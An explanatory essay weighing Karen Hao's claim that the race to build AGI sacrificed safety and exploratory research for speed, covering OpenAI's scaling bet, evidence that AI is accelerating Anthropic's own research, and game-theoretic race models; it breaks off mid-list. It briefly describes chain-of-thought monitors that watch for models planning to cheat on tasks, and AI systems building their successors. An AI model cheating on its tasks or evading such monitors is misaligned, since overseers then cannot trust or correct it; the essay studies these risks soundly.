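# Does the race to build AGI sacrifice safety, efficiency and exploratory research for speed?

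## What is the argument that AI companies put speed above everything else?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions vary, and researchers have no agreed test for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build it, mostly by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods. The companies compete hard to build the most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models.

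Karen Hao, an American journalist, thinks the race to build AGI has done lasting damage to the field. She argues that once OpenAI treated AGI as a prize for whoever built it first, speed came to outrank safety, efficiency and exploratory research. She makes this case in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) and summarized it for the news site TechCrunch in September 2025. Hao has covered AI since 2018 and was the first reporter to profile OpenAI. She spent three days there in 2019, as she recalls in a Democracy Now! interview about the book, also titled *Empire of AI* (2026).

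### What developers do when they build a model

A language model starts as a network of billions of numbers, set more or less at random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run text through the network, and at each word a program adjusts the numbers to make the correct next word slightly more likely. Given "she put the kettle on the", an untrained model assigns "senator" about the same probability as "stove". After enough adjustments, it assigns "stove" a much higher probability. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers or finished tasks, such as code that passes its tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the result as "grown more than designed". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes it mainly to one simple step that the computers repeat an enormous number of times.

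Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model. It depends on how fast each chip is, how many chips there are and how long they run (Wink, 2025, *Empire of AI*, reading notes on Hao's book). For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 30 days perform about 10^24 operations in total, a one followed by 24 zeros. A company that wants ten times as much compute can buy more chips, buy faster ones or run the same chips for ten months, and a company in a race will not want to wait.

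An algorithmic improvement is a method that reaches the same performance with less arithmetic. If a new network design halves the number of operations needed, the developer can train an equally good model at half the cost, or spend the full budget and get a better one. So efficient methods do not by themselves reduce the use of chips or electricity, which matters for what Hao hopes to get from them.

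Safety research covers alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to act on acceptable values) as well as understanding, testing and monitoring models and preventing their misuse. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, a monitor reads the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, looking for signs that a model plans to cheat on its task. Pachocki calls this OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work.

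Exploratory research is work on unproven ideas that may take years to produce useful results, or may never produce any. A group might spend two years trying to combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long urged, and end up with nothing usable. Neural networks were themselves exploratory research in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others worked on them well before they had the data or the computers to make them successful.

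### Hao's argument in five steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. OpenAI defined the pursuit of AGI as a contest in which the victor takes all.
2. In such a contest speed matters most, so it outranked efficiency, safety and exploratory research.
3. The fastest route was to feed more data and computing power into techniques that already existed.
4. Rivals did the same rather than fall behind.
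5. Developers could have worked on better algorithms, which would have reduced the data and computing power they needed, at some cost in speed.

Hao supports the first step by contrasting OpenAI with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), she says that DeepMind also talked about AGI but did not treat it as a race or as something that needed enormous resources. OpenAI's founders presented their laboratory as the anti-Google and argued that the good side had to reach AGI first. In her interview with The Intercept, she adds that the villain has changed over time from Google to China, but the story still has a finish line. Wink quotes her phrase for the resulting mood, "the need to be first or to perish".

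OpenAI's 2018 Charter complicates this argument. TNW (2018) reported at the time that it included a promise to stand down if another group came close to AGI, which is an odd promise for a company that cares only about winning. The definition of AGI is another complication. Hao told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that nobody can say what AGI is because there is no scientific consensus on what intelligence is. If she is right, no company can know that it has won. But companies can still race if they believe AGI can be reached, and the second step of her argument requires only that belief.

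That second step is an inference about priorities, and the book's prologue supports it with cases from several companies. Hao writes in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* that staff at the Chinese company Baidu who were applying AI to drug discovery had to suspend their work and give their chips to the team building a rival to ChatGPT. She also writes that companies which once paid for sprawling exploratory research "can no longer afford to do so" because generative AI costs so much. This mechanism differs slightly from the one in the TechCrunch interview, where haste, rather than cost, pushes other work aside. Unlimited money would remove the problem of cost but not the problem of haste.

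Hao's reporting on why OpenAI chose scale is more mixed than the five steps suggest. She told Brodsky, in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, that the company's leaders had different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, believed that a large enough neural network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, saw exponential scaling as the fastest path to dominance. Greg Brockman, the president, concentrated on the engineering. Only Altman's reason is plainly a racing motive, and Sutskever would presumably have wanted bigger networks even without competitors.

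The transformer, the type of neural network behind OpenAI's GPT models, came from Google researchers in 2017, but scaling it up took a good deal of new work. "No one had trained across 10,000 chips before," Hao said in that interview, and OpenAI's engineers had to invent ways to split a model across machines and save partial runs in case of failure. By one measure that she cites in the prologue, GPT-4 was reportedly over fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, released five years earlier.

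The fourth step has the most straightforward evidence. Hao writes that Google merged its AI laboratories into Google DeepMind after OpenAI overtook it, and that Microsoft laid off ten thousand workers around the time it invested $10 billion in OpenAI. She counts Meta and Anthropic among the companies that joined the rush.

For the last step, she gives examples of another way to build AI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed relatively few chips and won its developers a Nobel Prize. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a speech recogniser from 310 hours of donated recordings. It used two graphics chips and reached 86% accuracy, according to Wink's notes. By comparison, OpenAI used 680,000 hours of audio from the web for its speech model Whisper. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao also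 says that the field was moving towards "tiny AI" and small, carefully chosen datasets before OpenAI came to dominate.

These are real achievements, but each system does one job. They show that a narrow tool can be built cheaply, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have cheaply built a general assistant like ChatGPT, which is what OpenAI was after. Hao describes a more relevant case in Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, where she says that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips by American export controls, found more efficient ways to train general models. She adds that she is no expert on Chinese AI. The example is also limited because those companies could learn from the work of others who had already scaled.

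### OpenAI's account of the same decision

OpenAI does not deny that it chose to pursue scale. Pachocki writes that the company "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after several projects, including robotics, early language models and systems that learned by playing against themselves, had improved consistently as they grew. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned for and focused its research on "a small number of very scalable directions". Its leaders believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI would affect the world.

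Older documents support his dates. OpenAI has said that its 2017 work on the video game Dota showed it needed much more compute than it had imagined, and in another post it says its founders then understood the cost to be billions of dollars a year. The belief about influence is also old. On an archived mission page, OpenAI explains that by being "at the forefront of the field" it could shape the conditions under which AGI arrives.

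An email from OpenAI's early years states the reasoning more bluntly. OpenAI published it in 2024 during its dispute with Elon Musk, and AI Singapore's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) reprinted it. The writer argues that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, that data, compute and infrastructure drove progress, and that algorithmic advances alone were "inert" without scale. The writer adds that anyone could read a published method and implement it almost at once. This partly explains why a company in a race would prefer investing in chips to developing new methods, since a rival can copy a method in weeks but not a data centre. By that logic, a race pushes money towards compute even if algorithms are just as good a source of progress, which helps Hao's case more than the writer probably intended.

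Hao and Pachocki agree on a surprising amount. She says OpenAI's executives settled on scale within a year and a half of the founding in late 2015, which matches his date. Both describe a deliberate choice made in order to lead. He even concedes part of her complaint about exploratory research, at least for OpenAI, when he says the company narrowed its research to a few directions. Gwern, an independent writer who followed the subject closely, remarked around the release of GPT-3 in 2020 on how unpopular the scaling hypothesis still was. That fits Hao's view that nothing about this form of AI was inevitable. It also means OpenAI was making a scientific bet that most of the field rejected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it merely chose the easy option.

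Hao and OpenAI's executives disagree about whether there was an alternative to scaling. Hao told Democracy Now! that the executives thought they "had to" scale, but she disputes those words because she sees many other ways to make progress in AI. Both sides could be right, since they are partly talking about different things. Pachocki's "only way" refers to how OpenAI could be at the frontier, while Hao is talking about progress in general, including tools for medicine and education that don't need a frontier model.

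Hao and Pachocki do contradict each other on algorithms, though. Hao treats better algorithms as a substitute for compute, since a company that develops them needs fewer chips. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made "along the path of scaling", and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. If he is right, a laboratory that had used fewer chips would also have found fewer good methods. His essay gives little evidence for this. The laboratories with the most compute also employ many of the best-paid researchers, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether the compute or the researchers produced the ideas. He is also defending a decision that his company has staked its future on, though he is not enthusiastic about racing and now calls for voluntary slowdowns.

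### What kind of evidence would settle it

Hao makes claims about what happened and a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The claims about what happened can be checked against records. To find out whether companies neglected safety, one can look at how many people worked on it, how much compute they got, how long they had to test a model before release and whether managers overruled them. For exploratory research, one can look at publications, budgets and the movement of scientists between universities and industry.

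Whether a company is neglecting safety can depend on how its spending is measured. If a company's safety spending rises from $10 million to $50 million over a few years while its total budget grows from $100 million to $1 billion, safety spending has grown fivefold but its share of the budget has halved. A defender will cite the growth, and a critic will cite the smaller share. Which measure is better depends on whether the dangers grow with the size of the effort.

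Evidence of neglect also may not show that the race caused it. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggests another cause in *What if tech execs don’t really need all these data centers*. She points out that companies with cloud-computing businesses have dominated AI laboratories for a decade and can bear the cost of large models more easily than smaller competitors can. Such a company has a reason to favour scale whether or not it fears losing a race to AGI.

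Historical records cannot settle the claim that developers could have put algorithms first and done well. The best available evidence is indirect. It consists of measurements of how much compute new methods have saved, tests of whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones, and the results of companies that had few chips. All of this evidence comes from a period when other developers were scaling up, so it cannot directly show what would have happened if none had.

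Hao's evidence is also getting old. She finished the book in January 2025, and its prologue includes doubts about whether generative AI would have much economic value. By September 2026, Pachocki described reasoning models as a fast-growing part of the economy that was starting to push the boundaries of science. Scaling has achieved more than she expected, so the approach she prefers now has to match better results. Her complaint about safety does not depend on those doubts, and if anything it becomes more pressing as the models improve.

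Whether the slower path would have been better also depends on the goal. In her prologue, Hao asks for better health care and education, clean air and water, and a faster move away from fossil fuels. If the slower path had produced a dozen more systems like AlphaFold by now, but general-purpose assistants only in the 2030s, she would probably call that a success, while OpenAI, which was founded to build AGI, would not.

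## Is the race to AGI winner-take-all?

Hao's argument starts from the claim that OpenAI treated AGI as a winner-take-all race. A race is winner-take-all if the first to finish gets nearly all the value or power, even when the second finishes soon afterwards. Suppose two companies build equally good systems a month apart. If the first ends up with 95% of the profits, that month was worth almost any sacrifice. If the split is 55% to 45%, the month was worth far less, and the first company could have spent it on testing without losing much profit.

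The prize could be commercial, such as a lasting hold on a market like Google's in web search. It could also be military or political power to do things that rivals can neither prevent nor respond to, such as shutting down another country's computer networks. Winning one kind of prize doesn't guarantee the other, since a company could sell most of the world's AI office assistants and have no power over any government. A state could also gain a decisive military advantage from a system that earns no money.

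AGI may not bring a winner-take-all prize, but even a weak belief that it will is enough to start a race. A chief executive who sees a 10% chance that the leading company will take everything still has a reason to hurry, because coming second would be ruinous in that case.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with another group that came close to AGI and to assist it instead, but only if the group was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said the promise might take effect, for example, when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

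If every laboratory had made this promise and kept it, a laboratory would have lost much less by coming second, and the final stage of building AGI would have been a joint effort. But only OpenAI made it, and OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is close to AGI.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in 2025, but its conduct suggests that the clause has little force. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top score on a capability index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, and OpenAI released a new family of competing models a month later. The clause's trigger also no longer seems remote. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028 at 60%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites his forecast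 as evidence that progress may accelerate. The forecast describes something short of AGI, over a period slightly longer than two years, but it is close enough to the trigger that one would expect OpenAI to be discussing the clause if it meant to honour it.

### How a lead could last

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. A company with better models gets more research done, so it builds the next model sooner, and that model does still more research.

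When AI speeds up the leader's progress, rivals don't automatically fall further behind in time. If a leader is six months ahead of a follower and both improve by 14 points a year on some scale, the gap is 7 points. If AI help then doubles the leader's pace, and the follower gets the same boost six months later, once its own models are good enough, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap has grown to 14 points. The delay grows only if the leader has something the follower can't reproduce with equally good models, such as more chips or a secret method.

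The wider gap could still matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerates, small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in their power. Nobody knows how large a lead on a benchmark index would be a decisive advantage.

### Is this already happening at Anthropic?

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

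According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

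METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

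Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR took no payment from Anthropic and that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

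Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

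The most interesting objection came that month from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's rate also doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the one from reinforcement learning, one might expect the overall frontier to be moving at four times its original speed by now. Instead, each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later.

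If Anthropic was late to a method that others already had, its surge was catching up, and is little evidence of whether a leader can pull away. But if its own models are speeding up its research, its lead could help it pull further ahead.

Some evidence favours nostalgebraist. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the earlier speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, and METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. But its estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone one can argue for a single jump around Claude Mythos, a large model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and no other change in pace, but he thinks the internal models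 rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong tried a compromise, fitting the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

A further objection is that if AI help had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect something similar at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) summarizes data that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. That number is a crude measure, though, because researchers may be running better experiments or may lack the chips to run more.

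Models also offer little help on some tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete and added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

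Anthropic probably sped up, and AI probably helped, but the public evidence can't show that the effect compounds. A one-off gain would leave progress faster but steady, while a strong feedback loop would make it keep getting faster. Another year of data should help distinguish the two, as would a second speed-up at OpenAI.

### Why better algorithms might not produce a runaway lead

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly academic economists, ask when the feedback loop would be strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. In their model, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Working against this, ideas usually get harder to find. The loop sustains itself if

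return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Each term measures how much one quantity grows, proportionally, when another grows. The economists put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the last at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between compute and scores on the Epoch index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

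To test this, the economists use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made staff more than nine times as productive. The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

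The result depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate, and the economists also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. Using the newer estimate and keeping the other inputs the same lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. So the paper is much more useful for deciding what to measure than for ruling out a runaway lead.

Compute could hold the loop back in another way. The usual assumption is that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, so that a company could keep improving on a fixed set of chips. But some methods give large savings only in large training runs. The economists illustrate an extreme case with the formula

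capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more chips. A laboratory whose AI researchers found a decade's worth of improvements overnight would have to wait for its data centres to catch up, which would give its rivals time to find or copy some of the same methods.

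They also give a counter-argument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and rapid self-improvement might still be possible.

Finding new methods takes chips as well. The economists cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. AI agents doing research also seem to run out of good ideas sooner than people do. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

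The need for chips doesn't necessarily make the race more equal. Better models bring in revenue, and revenue buys chips, so a commercial leader could build an advantage even without AI systems that do research. That depends on whether the leader can keep its customers.

### How close the followers are

So far, no company has held the lead for long. By Epoch AI's scores, it changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and no company has led for that long since. Google took the lead twice in 2025 but held it for only 16 and 23 days.

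The table gives each developer's best score by mid-August 2026. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's data, is the time between that model's release and the first release of any model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | led on release |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | led on release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
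| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

So eight companies were within about half a year of the frontier. The table understates Google's position, because the company's entry comes from its line of smaller, faster models. The scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was too small to be sure of. Three points is two or three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

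Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a leader can charge. On the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind in November 2025, and its Kimi K2.5 was just under six months behind in January 2026. These lags vary widely, but they don't suggest that a company can keep a capability to itself for years.

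No company has secured a lasting lead in revenue either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue grew tenfold a year while the rival grew fourfold, it would have a quarter of the rival's revenue after one year and more than 60% after two. OpenAI had the early lead, the best-known product and a great deal of money, but a smaller rival still gained on it. Todd also expects fierce competition from open models to keep prices below the value customers get.

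A market with two or three very large companies is concentrated but not winner-take-all. Smaller companies may still never earn back what they spend.

The evidence is weaker on whether the race is winner-take-all in military or political terms. Public scores leave out unreleased models, which a company would use to speed up its own research. Developers who train for benchmarks can also look closer to the frontier than they are. Competition was close from 2023 to 2026, but AI did only part of the research then, so that record can't rule out one developer pulling far ahead once AI does most of the research.

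### How fast a lead turns into power

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving fast. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. If a hospital needs two years to rearrange its work around a new model, a developer six months behind will have an equivalent to sell long before the hospital has finished.

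This is a good argument that being slightly early doesn't win a commercial prize. It is weaker when applied to the feedback loop, because an AI company can use its own new model at once. An army or intelligence agency might also adopt a model quickly for one narrow purpose, such as breaking into computers.

### How talk of a race helps create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous whether or not anyone was racing. A government that hears its rival is rushing to build a decisive weapon has a reason to rush too, and to treat safety rules and cooperation as delays. When the rival sees this and responds, each side's fear looks justified. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

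In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing the United States to superintelligence, although Americans often justified their own haste by saying that it was. In his view, the claim that China was racing could lead it to start.

Their argument explains how a false belief can last, but rhetoric is only part of the cause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete for customers and researchers even if nobody mentioned AGI or China. Some people who talk about a race have also seen evidence that the public hasn't. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That precaution suggests the company believes that being ahead is valuable and that a lead can be lost.

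## Why would a race lead developers to neglect safety?

A race threatens safety when precautions use up time, staff or chips that would otherwise help a company get ahead, and when much of the harm from skipping them would fall on other people. A company can also try to be first without being careless, for example by hiring better researchers while testing every model as thoroughly as before. Researchers have built mathematical models of races in which both conditions hold to work out how much safety a developer would give up.

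### A model of the race

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c that it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

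score = c − s.

Every precaution therefore sets a team back in the race. Once the winner has built its AI, the chance of a disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team loses by coming second, so it is high whenever the prize is close to winner-take-all, even if the teams don't dislike each other.

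Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage d. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level slightly below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, so the follower can expect (1 − e)s. Staying behind is at least as good if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − d,

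which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses

s = d/e,

or 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff from second place is already 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If enmity halves to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

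At the original level of enmity, both teams would do better if they agreed to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then break the agreement and win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its own payoff to almost 0.8. The leader therefore risks losing if it chooses complete safety, unless something stops the follower from doing this.

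The risk of disaster depends heavily on the share left for second place. If companies care only about profits and the winner gets 95% of them, enmity is about 0.95, and a lead of 0.2 leaves a disaster risk of 79%. If the split is 55% to 45%, enmity is only about 0.18, which is less than the lead, so the leader chooses complete safety.

### When the danger is greatest

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when μ is high, skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Their formulas give the following disaster risks when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

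| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous because each team is less likely to win by skill alone. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

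Risk falls as skill becomes more important. For two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1, it drops from 67% to 42% to 23% as μ, the importance of skill, rises from 1 to 2 to 4.

The most surprising result is that knowing teams' capabilities makes the race less safe. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has a reason to neglect safety. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, have neither reason. At lower enmity between teams, though, those that know everyone's capability can be safer than those that know only their own.

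By these standards, AI in 2026 looks dangerous. Several companies compete, the leaders are close together, and public benchmarks show roughly where each one stands. But in the model, a single winner builds a single AI, and nobody learns along the way. Real companies release many systems, and they can learn from a minor failure in one before they build the next.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

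e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65% of the time if m is 6 and 95% of the time if m is 30. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches d/e again, with e as enmity.

When luck helps decide the race, cutting corners improves a state's odds less, so states usually take more care. Luck also changes how knowledge of rivals affects safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, as long as m is below about 6, because some states discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile programme of the late 1950s, when officials believed exaggerated reports of Soviet progress and built in a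 hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side's own caution then gives less protection, so both take less care. This seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once.

A big lead doesn't always reduce risk, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wide gap was riskier than a narrow one when the two sides were very hostile. In the 2013 model, a wide gap always makes the leader safer.

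Economists took up the subject in 2026, and they mostly agree about how the number of competitors affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total budget among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions building it.

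In the same model, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms, because each has enough for safety as well as speed, but raises it when there are many. Rationing computing power could therefore increase the risk if only a few firms are competing.

A race can be dangerous even if every company keeps its safety budget intact. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each spend a fixed 5% of their compute on safety and choose only how much to spend on making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a laboratory that moves faster has less of it when it reaches dangerous capabilities. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.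 Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan separates two reasons for the difference. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of beating its rivals to the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If each laboratory counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%. The two motives strengthen each other, so neither percentage measures the effect of one motive alone.

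Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of competition that would produce that split. The figures illustrate how the mechanism works, but they don't measure how hard real companies are racing. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% at every laboratory, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by going faster.

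### When racing stops being worthwhile

If a race is dangerous enough, selfish companies might prefer not to run it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on three quantities:

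- α, how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits
- β, how strongly its rival's capability lowers them
- g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed

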